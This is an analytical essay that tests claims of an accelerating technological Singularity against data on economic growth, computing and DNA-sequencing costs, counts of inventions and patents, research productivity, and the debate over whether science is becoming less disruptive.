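In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), a long study he described as informal, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that the ancient figures could support claims like these. He tested the idea that growth rates had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, and rejected it.

The papers' figures are not fully independent of one another. Kremer took most of his from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong built his output series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series. Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for everything before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying that they did not often pull numbers "out of the sky."

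Early output figures are derived largely from population estimates, so fitting a curve to them adds hardly any new information. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. DeLong estimated missing incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two that held from about 1850 to 1950.

Growth certainly sped up, even if the early population estimates are far off. If there were 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, average growth up to AD 1 falls from 0.037% a year to 0.028%, which is still far above the rate for hunters and far below any modern one. The errors can hide whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps, but even Kremer's own table fits a smooth acceleration poorly. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, population doubled from 7 to 14 million, growing 0.069% a year. Between AD 1 and 1600 it grew by 0.073%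 a year, almost the same rate, although there were some thirty times as many people. Kremer could point to the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, which held down the later figure. Hanson's long farming phase with a constant growth rate explains the similar rates without relying on those disasters.

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that rejecting B = 1 misses the point, because any B above zero still leads to a singularity. His own estimate was 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but a single value of B fitted to a history with two large steps will also come out above zero, even if growth was constant between the steps, so the estimate can't settle which description is correct. Cold Takes' later *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. Work on more recent centuries leans towards steps. Philippon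 (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and were otherwise roughly constant in absolute terms.

### A Singularity in the past

If growth changed in steps, the largest step on record may have been the Singularity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a short 2010 essay, "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone", that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century. The title uses the physics term for everything that can already have affected us. Shalizi pointed out that technology grew exponentially and unpredictably in that period and transformed how people lived, thought and organised themselves. He also counted markets and bureaucracies as the vast inhuman intelligences expected of a Singularity, since they process information on a scale no person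 can follow.

DeLong (2013) agreed in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, adding that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Hanson had also written in 2008 that the Industrial Revolution was clearly worthy of the name "singularity".

The argument works well against Kurzweil's definition. Output went from doubling about every 900 years to doubling every 15, which changed most people's lives irreversibly and in ways their ancestors could not have foreseen. Kurzweil might answer that he meant something even faster, but then he would need to say how fast. The argument works less well against Vinge's definition, which requires a mind that surpasses people in every intellectual dimension. Markets can solve problems that no individual can, but they could already do that in ancient Rome.

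Anyone who says that the Singularity began around 2010 therefore needs a criterion that was met in 2010 but not in 1850. Growth in population or output does not meet this need, because by 2010 population growth had been slowing for four decades and output was growing more slowly than Roodman's equation predicted from earlier history. In the 19th century, output had grown much faster than the equation predicted. By these measures, 2010 falls within a period of fast, fairly steady growth that began with industrialisation. The first signs of a Singularity would have to appear in something narrower than the whole economy, such as the cost of a particular technology.

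## The cost of computing and of DNA sequencing

The price of computing has fallen further than that of any other good or service on record, so if any technology was accelerating in the 2000s, computing should have been. Kurzweil took his most precise figures from computing, and other researchers built and tested similar records at about the same time.

### Forty-nine machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. On his logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would give a straight line, but his points curved upwards, so if his figures are right, growth was faster than exponential. By his count, computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

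Most of this history came before Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Kurzweil counted the chip as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His best evidence that engineers could change methods again was that they had already done so four times without interrupting the trend.

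He fitted a formula to the machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

where t is the year. This is a double exponential. It gives a doubling time of about three years in the 1920s and 1.2 years in 2000, and the doubling time drops below one year in about 2015.

Kurzweil derived the same shape from his argument about better tools and growing investment, but he made a small mistake in the algebra. His printed solution has t² in the exponent, which means the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

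### A longer record with a break in it

The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 devices. He measured their speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated early machines by how fast they added, and modern ones by benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. The cost of each machine included interest, depreciation and running costs. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

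The table shows how many years computation per dollar took to double. The first column of figures uses Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period, and the second uses Nordhaus's estimated rates.

| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1945 | 2.9 | no clear growth |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
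| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The two records differ most for the years before 1945. Kurzweil's doubling every three years implies that computation per dollar improved about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus's rates imply about 12-fold. Nordhaus thought mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten by the 1930s. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) instead puts the gain in speed between 1900 and 1940 at a thousandfold.

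These early figures are not very reliable. Nordhaus found reasonably good data on price and performance for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and he warned of large errors before 1945. But Kurzweil's claim of a smoothly shortening doubling time depends on these figures. If there was little progress before the war, the record looks more like a single large jump in the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

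Nordhaus's doubling times also changed unevenly after 1945. They lengthened until the 1980s, for reasons he could not explain, and then became very short. Growth in the last decade of his data was slightly slower than in the decade before, although the difference is within the margin of error. In the early 2000s computing was improving extremely fast, but there was no sign that the rate was still rising.

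Even for modern machines, the measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. When Nordhaus compared two sets of benchmarks on the same 30 computers, performance per dollar grew at 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years. The rate also depends on whether the price is for the processor or the whole computer. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a processor worth $218, and the price of the other parts was probably falling more slowly.

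### Testing for superexponential growth

Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues, all at or linked to the Santa Fe Institute, tested the claim statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six series from a database that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. These covered data storage, data transmission and speed of calculation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six went back to the nineteenth century. The series contained only record-breaking devices, so missing data on ordinary machines didn't matter.

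The main model was

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. The important number is λ. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. A positive λ gives slower growth, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola, whose doubling time shortens by 0.693 × |λ| years with every year that passes. If λ were −0.05, for example, a doubling time of three years would shrink to about 2.65 after a decade and reach zero after 87 years.

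Nagy and his colleagues also allowed for correlation between errors in nearby years. If one record-breaking machine lies above the trend, the next one probably will too, and a method that treats the two as independent will understate the uncertainty.

They found that λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected a single exponential. They then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra adjustable numbers. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which model was best. The dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were far too uncertain to use.

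This result may support Kurzweil less than it seems to. If growth followed two joined exponentials, computing accelerated once, perhaps in the 1940s, and has grown at a constant rate since. A single exponential fits such a history badly, even though the growth rate was not rising in 2000. Nagy and colleagues warned that curves fitted to past data may predict the future poorly. Their data also came from a 2006 database, so they could show almost nothing about how chips changed after about 2005.

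Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Koh and Magee as part of its evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. It also argues that S-curves describe only short stretches of these trends.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and they did not make chips hotter. A transistor uses power roughly in proportion to

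C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor of k. Capacitance falls to 1/k. If they also cut the voltage to 1/k and raise the clock speed by k, each transistor uses

(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

as much power. But k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the area gives off as much heat as before. In a typical generation of chips k was about 1.4, which meant twice as many transistors running 40% faster at no cost in heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

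The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed, heat per unit area doubles in each generation when engineers keep raising the clock speed by a factor of k, and rises by 40% even when they hold the clock speed constant. *Computing beyond Moore's Law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004.

Clock speeds levelled off at around 3 gigahertz in 2005, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Future computing boosts will need a revolution* (2010). Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* describes a 2014 Intel chip that ran at 4 gigahertz, only marginally faster than one from 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a projection of clock speeds up to 2016, taken from an industry roadmap. Rieber points out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that real speeds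 fell far short of the projection.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. *The Future of Computing Performance: Game Over or Next Level?* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council, stated that a single processor now improved "at a modest pace, if at all". It called for new programming methods that would let many processors share a task, and said that this was a good time for new kinds of chip.

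Several processors are a poor substitute for one fast one when the steps of a task depend on each other. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, when 90% of a task can run in parallel, four processors finish it 3.1 times as fast as one and 64 processors finish it 8.8 times as fast, but no number of processors can finish it ten times as fast.

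Growth in the capacity of memory chips also slowed. For twenty years, the capacity of the most common type quadrupled every three years, the equivalent of doubling every 18 months. From 1998 each doubling took two years, and between 2006 and 2010 there was only one. Rieber found exponential improvement in computation per dollar but not in clock speed or the price of memory, contrary to Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially.

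In 1993 Vinge had named a levelling-off as evidence against a Singularity, and clock speed did level off. But heat caused this, not the failure to automate design that he had in mind. The cost of computation, which mattered most to his forecast, was still falling.

### Did another method take over?

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. His candidates to replace it included three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing.

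Moore's law continued past his deadline. Intel's Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million transistors, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor released in 2020, had 54 billion, so the number had doubled about every 1.9 years. The A100 had nearly four times the area, so the number per unit area had doubled more slowly, about every 2.3 years. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but processors still consist mainly of flat silicon circuits.

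The cost of computation is a better test, because Kurzweil based his curve on it. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They combined benchmark scores with the prices of individual chips for ordinary processors, and used data from the research organisation Epoch AI for graphics processors. They state their rates in base-10 logarithms, so 10% a year in their tables means the cost halves about every three years, not every seven.

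The table gives the resulting doubling times for computation per dollar, in years.

| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 2005–2015 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 21 | 3.7 |

Coyle and Hampton say in their abstract that the decline in costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their estimates for ordinary processors also show a large slowdown after 2005. The discrepancy may be partly due to the kind of work counted. For whole-number calculations, the cost of running many tasks at once halved every 2.8 years between 2005 and 2015, while the cost of finishing one task quickly took 4.8 years to halve. One would expect this gap when extra cores replace higher clock speeds.

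The 21-year figure averages four benchmarks that differ widely, one of which shows costs rising. It may exaggerate how much the technology slowed, because chip shortages during the pandemic and demand from AI developers pushed prices up. The benchmarks also suit large servers better than phones or home computers. But even the best of the four has a doubling time of 5.9 years after 2015.

Graphics processors did better. They were designed to draw images, which requires the same simple calculation at millions of points, and machine learning needs similar arithmetic. For this kind of work p in Amdahl's law is close to 1, so thousands of simple arithmetic units do it faster than a few complicated ones. The overall improvement in computing depends on how much of the work people do on graphics processors. Under three different assumptions, Coyle and Hampton got doubling times of 16, 5.1 and 3.6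 years for ordinary and graphics processors combined from 2015 to 2022.

The graphics processor seems to be an improved use of Kurzweil's fifth method rather than a sixth method. It consists of the same silicon transistors as other chips, and it gets cheaper largely because those transistors shrink. Kurzweil listed parallel processing among the improvements in computer design that had accompanied the chip, not among its successors. Even if graphics processors count as a sixth method, they did not restore the old pace. Their computation per dollar improved about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives about 56,000-fold.

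If the cost of computation on graphics processors has continued to halve every 3.7 years, a dollar buys about 2.1 times as much computation in 2026 as in 2022. Kurzweil's formula gives 22 times as much. To match that, the doubling time for computation per dollar since 2022 would have to be under 11 months. AI developers have increased their use of computation much faster than its price has fallen, largely by spending more.

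Prices can also fall because of competition rather than better engineering. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of renting computers over the internet in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

The percentage growth rate of computation per dollar has therefore fallen since about 2005, which is evidence against continued superexponential growth. Either an S-curve or a shift to a slower exponential would explain the slowdown.

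### Reading a genome

Kurzweil also used DNA sequencing as an example of accelerating returns. He recalled that early critics of the Human Genome Project had calculated it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, yet scientists finished slightly ahead of the fifteen-year schedule. The largest improvement came later. In the early 2000s, one dollar paid for sequencing a few hundred base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, and Our World in Data reports that a dollar later paid for more than 133 million.

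The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what its sequencing centres spent to read one human genome:

| Date | Cost of one genome | Time to halve since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| January 2010 | $47,000 | under 4 months |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 1.1 years |
| May 2022 | $525 | 5.3 years |

Sequencing costs fell so steeply from 2008 because the centres replaced machines that read fragments of DNA in small batches with ones that read millions at the same time. Kurzweil called this kind of change a paradigm shift. Someone looking at these figures in 2010 would have seen a clear acceleration, with the halving time dropping from 1.6 years to under four months.

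Extending the trend from January 2010 gives very different costs for May 2022, depending on which years one uses to measure the rate:

| Years used to measure the rate | Predicted cost of a genome |
|---|---|
| October 2007 to January 2010 | a twenty-millionth of a dollar |
| September 2001 to January 2010 | $0.59 |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $250 |
| Actual cost | $525 |

The most recent data gave by far the worst forecast, that a genome would cost one dollar before the end of 2014. The older, slower trend came within about a factor of two of the actual figure, because the new machines had produced a single large drop in cost rather than a permanently faster decline. That drop lasted, so someone who had extended the 2001 to 2007 trend without knowing about the new machines would have expected a genome to cost about $14,000 in 2022, 27 times the actual cost.

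DNA sequencing therefore supports Kurzweil's claim that a new method can replace an old one, but not his claim that each change makes later progress faster, because costs fell more slowly after the burst than before it.

### Cheap computing and slow research

These figures don't measure how fast people make progress with computers or genomes. For example, *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals in information technology, puts the doubling time of processing power at 18 months and says that progress seemed to be accelerating. But it also notes that the field's scientific literature grew by only about 15% a year, doubling every five years.

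Nordhaus estimated that each hour of work in the United States had about a trillion times as much computing power available in 2005 as in the middle of the twentieth century. Output per hour had grown only a few-fold. One of his two reasons for the gap is that people do the most valuable calculations first. A company that buys computing until the last calculation is worth just what it costs will buy more when the price halves, but each extra calculation is worth less than the old price.

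His other reason is that a technology affects the economy in proportion to its share of the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of American capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If this equipment became 50% more productive in a year, it would have raised the productivity of the capital stock by 0.05% in 1945 and by 1.15%, or 23 times as much, in 2000. An economy can therefore speed up for a time because a fast-improving technology makes up more of it, even if that technology's improvement is slowing down.

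Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to chips. Suppose that sequencing and computing take up 20% of the time needed to develop a drug, and that laboratory work and trials on patients take up the rest. Even if sequencing and computing became instantaneous, researchers would finish only 1.25 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that researchers do everything else as before. Cheap computing may instead replace some of the slow steps, for example when engineers simulate car crashes and destroy fewer real cars. Kurzweil's argument depends on this happening across most of science and industry. Coyle and Hampton concluded in 2023 that a lack of computing power was not holding back productivity, and that firms were struggling to reorganise their work around computing.

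## Counts of inventions and patents

Cheaper computing and DNA sequencing should eventually lead to more inventions. Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist at a naval research centre in California, had noticed that advances kept arriving later than predicted. In 2005 he tried to count inventions, and he concluded from his count that innovation had peaked in 1873.

### 7,198 events

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) counts events listed in *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. The book lists 8,583 events, and Huebner used the 7,198 from 1453 onward, after the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation.

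He reasoned that if technology has no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, so the rate of invention per person should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, rising until half of all possible technology exists and then falling. He meant an economic limit. A canal across the continental United States is physically possible, but it would never pay for itself.

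The highest ten-year average in his data falls around 1845. The curve he fitted to the yearly figures peaks in 1873:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events a year per billion people, P is the world population in billions and t is the year. In 2000, P was about 6.1, so P^0.3078 is 1.74 and the first part of the formula gives 26.3. The exponential part multiplies this by 0.23, giving about 6 events a year per billion people, or 36 worldwide.

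Huebner also fitted the data up to 1873 with a curve on which the stock of technology grows by 0.7% a year without limit. The last column of the table shows the rate per billion people on that curve.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events a year, whole world | Events a year per billion people | Per billion people, if there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 1873 | 1.3 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
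| 1900 | 1.6 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 33 | 13 | 14 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 41 | 9 | 10 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 36 | 6 | 9 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Between 1873 and 2000, the rate per person fell by more than half, while the number of events worldwide rose by about 70%. Whether this looks like a slowdown or progress depends on which measure is used. But the total rose only until about 1980 on this curve, so neither measure shows lasting acceleration.

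Huebner expected the rate per person to rise if technology had no limit, but in the last column it falls from 16 to 9 on his own unlimited curve, because population grew faster than 0.7% a year in the 20th century. So most of the decline he found would have happened even without a limit.

### How close is the limit?

Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He calculated each percentage by dividing the number of events on the fitted curve up to that year by the total for the whole curve. His estimate implies that only about 1,300 more events of the kind that Bunch and Hellemans listed will ever occur.

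The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell shape. Huebner's formula makes the rate per person fall towards zero, and faster as population grows, so it was bound to produce a limit. The accumulated events don't clearly show a limit. In 2004 the unlimited curve stood at 90% of Huebner's supposed limit, only slightly above the 85% on the limited curve.

Neither curve supports Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Even if growth has no limit, the stock of technology on Huebner's list and the number of events a year both double only about once a century.

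### Who counts as an innovator?

Dividing the number of innovations by world population assumes that everyone has a chance to invent. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of that population. If so, the rate per innovator fell less than the rate per person, and may not have fallen at all.

Huebner had seen part of this problem. He noted that many people lived in poor countries that had fast-growing populations and contributed little to new technology. But he thought dividing by population made the decline look comparatively mild. Dividing by world output per head would have made it 2.55 times as steep, because output per head grew 9.6-fold in the 20th century while population grew only 3.8-fold. Education had also improved. In the United States, inflation-adjusted spending on education per head rose about sixfold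 between 1950 and 2002.

The number of innovation events per person, or per dollar of education, shows how hard innovation has become. Claims that the Singularity was approaching are about how fast the world was changing, so the total number of events matters more for judging them. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), a New Scientist article, gives the latest measured rate as seven events a year per billion people. With the population of the 1990s, this makes about 40 a year, roughly the same as the fitted total for 1980.

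The events vary enormously in importance. Bunch and Hellemans included 37 separate entries on space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that removing such small improvements would make the decline steeper. If Bunch and Hellemans remembered recent events better than distant ones, as may have happened with the milestone lists, the true decline would also be steeper than the one Huebner found. If they were cautious about including recent inventions, it would be less steep.

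### Innovation under the hood

The best-known reply came from John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who expected a Singularity between 2040 and 2080. He told Adler that he accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed a growing share of innovation, because progress was moving "under the hood", into computing processes that people no longer notice. Building a modern car, for example, takes a lot of computation for design, supply chains and factory automation, but no history book lists each improvement as an event. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports the similar point that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but contain very different technologies.

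Smart also explained why human innovation might level off. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, includes a summary by stbalbach (2005) that compares innovation to population growth and energy use, which saturate as people become richer. In this account, people whose material needs are met care less about new technology and turn to personal growth. One commenter doubted this and expected people to invent new needs.

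Huebner was not persuaded, and told Adler that it made no difference whether an innovation came from humans or machines. If the people who chronicle technology don't notice it, he said, "then it is probably a minor event."

This answer is inadequate because thousands of small improvements can add up to a large one, as they did in the cost of computing, even if none of them merits an entry in a book. It also means that no omission could count against his claim, since anything missing from the list is minor by definition.

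Smart's claim can be tested if hidden innovation has visible results, such as cheaper or better products and faster growth in output per hour. If it need not have any such results, it is indistinguishable from no innovation. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, suggested a similar test when he told Adler that he wanted to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. He said that some had followed exponential trends while others had not.

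Huebner's claim of a decline can also be tested, with a new list of events since 2004 compiled to Bunch and Hellemans's standards. His curve falls below three events per billion people in 2024, although he warned against reading the date precisely. Kurzweil objected that any such list of events is arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the milestone lists he had used for his own chart.

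### Patents per head

Patents avoid some of these problems because a patent office records exactly how many it grants. Huebner divided the number granted each year to US residents by the US population and found that this rate peaked in 1916. Bailey reports that the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. Smart looked up newer figures and found that it had reached 95%.

Huebner had noticed an upswing in the 1990s, but still thought that a bell curve described the data better than an exponential. With Smart's figures, neither curve fits well. The rate halves over 70 years and then nearly doubles in 20, which looks more like a long slump and a recovery.

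Patenting accelerated after 1985, but patents per person did not accelerate over the whole period. Because the population had roughly tripled, the total number of patents a year was a little under three times as high as at the peak. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, it would have grown about 500-fold in those 90 years.

Because a patent is a legal claim, a rise in the number of patents may reflect changes in what the law allows or in how much companies want to protect themselves from competitors, as well as more inventions.

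### A brake on science

Huebner suggested that people might already have found most of the useful technologies, or that the human brain might be reaching its limits, to explain the decline he reported. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an argument similar to the second explanation in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article in MIT's Technology Review.

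Allen and Greaves pointed out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes past progress and, unlike a law of physics, may stop holding. A Singularity by 2045 would require software as capable as the human mind, as well as faster hardware. They thought that writing this software would require a scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought, and that this kind of understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

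Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with "Don't Underestimate the Singularity". He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. He also thought that Allen and Greaves had greatly overestimated the complexity of the brain, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression and the design it encodes can't be more complicated than that. In his view, the brain looks complicated because it repeats the same structures a huge number of times.

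The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be. It is little help in estimating how much work people must do to find that description, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from its results. The comparison with gases also has a weakness, because physicists can explain why molecules behave predictably in large numbers, but Kurzweil had no similar theory of inventors.

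Kurzweil may still have been right that people could build capable software without much brain science. Allen and Greaves assumed that engineers would have to understand the mind before they could imitate it, and this was the weakest point in their argument. The complexity brake is a broader claim about research, and economists had a way to measure it.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (American Economic Review, 2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided progress in several fields by the research effort behind it. According to RMIT's summary of the study, *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, a given amount of scientific or technological output now takes far more researchers and money than it once did.

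Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The method starts from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year throughout the period. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold while that growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over about 43 years, this means research effort grew by 6.7% a year and research productivity fell at the same rate, halving about every ten years.

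This fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use computers to design chips, so better tools should speed up progress in chips if they do so in any field. The tools improved, but not as fast as the problems got harder. Kurzweil's law also includes growing investment, which seems to account for most of the progress in chips.

The result depends on the unit, as Huebner's did. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. Measured in transistors added, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. Percentages seem the better unit for testing a claim about exponential growth, but Philippon found that productivity tends to grow by constant absolute amounts, which suggests that percentages aren't always the natural unit.

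### What happens when effort stops growing

If research gets harder as chips improve, the exponent on X in the equation behind Kurzweil's law is below 1:

X′ = c · R · X^φ

Here X is the number of transistors on a chip, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. If X grows by 35% a year while R grows by 6.7%, φ must be about 0.81. The growth rate, X′/X, is then cR divided by X^0.19. Growth is steady as long as R and X^0.19 rise at the same rate, but a chart of X does not show that this steady growth requires more and more researchers.

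If R stops growing, X^0.19 continues to rise and the growth rate falls. After t years it is

35% / (1 + 0.067t)

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 30 | 12% | 6.0 years |

Over those 30 years, chips improve about 300-fold, whereas with growing effort they would have improved about 36,000-fold. Progress never reaches a ceiling in this model, but a trend that had held for decades fades within 10 to 20 years, even without research cuts or a physical barrier.

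Effort that grows by 6.7% a year doubles about every ten years. Like the growing investment in Kurzweil's law, this growth can't continue forever, because world population now grows by less than 1% a year. AI systems that do research could postpone the slowdown or prevent it.

### Do new papers replace old ones?

The studies described so far count events, patents or researchers. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in *Nature* in January 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk tried to measure how individual discoveries affect earlier work. They used 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010.

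They worked with a score called the CD index. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the new paper and ignore the sources it drew on. If it builds on that work, later authors should cite both. The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and its sources, and R the number that cite only its sources. If five papers cite only the new one, three cite both and two cite only its sources, the score is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, for a paper that completely displaces its predecessors, and the lowest is −1. Over its first five years, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which also contributed to a Nobel Prize but extended an existing theorem, scores −0.22.

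The average score for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. The variety of words in titles also shrank. But most of the decline in scores came early, and for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because researchers published far more work of other kinds. As with Huebner's events, one can describe this record as a decline or as stability. It is hard to call it acceleration, since the number of highly disruptive works barely changed while the number of researchers and papers grew enormously.

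### The missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing its sources, so B and R are both zero. A single later citation then gives the paper the highest possible score, F/F = 1.

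Old records lack references more often than new ones. Suppose that every paper recorded with its references scores 0 and every paper recorded without them scores 1. If 40% of records lack references in one year and 5% in a later year, the average score falls from 0.40 to 0.05 even though science hasn't changed.

An error in plotting software left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the Nature paper's charts, but the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller but remained. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

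Park and colleagues tested their result by shuffling citations at random. Holst and colleagues repeated the test and found nearly the same decline in the shuffled data, because a paper without references still has none after shuffling. This damages the original result, since random citations can't reflect a change in the character of science.

*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) attributes part of the decline in patents' disruptiveness to truncation. When a database starts in 1976, it cuts off references to older patents, so patents from its first years seem to have few predecessors. The paper also reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. This is the best evidence for acceleration in the dispute, though a growing number of patents would raise the count even if the share of disruptive ones stayed the same.

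### The dispute up to 2026

Park and his co-authors replied to Holst and colleagues in 2025. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they used the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a significant decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Park and his two co-authors on the 2023 paper also helped write the 2026 account.

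Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies and found that the large majority reported a decline. These studies are not fully independent, because at least 27 of them use either Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, or SciSciNet, which derives from it. Holst and colleagues found millions of papers with missing references in SciSciNet, and the same error could affect many of the studies.

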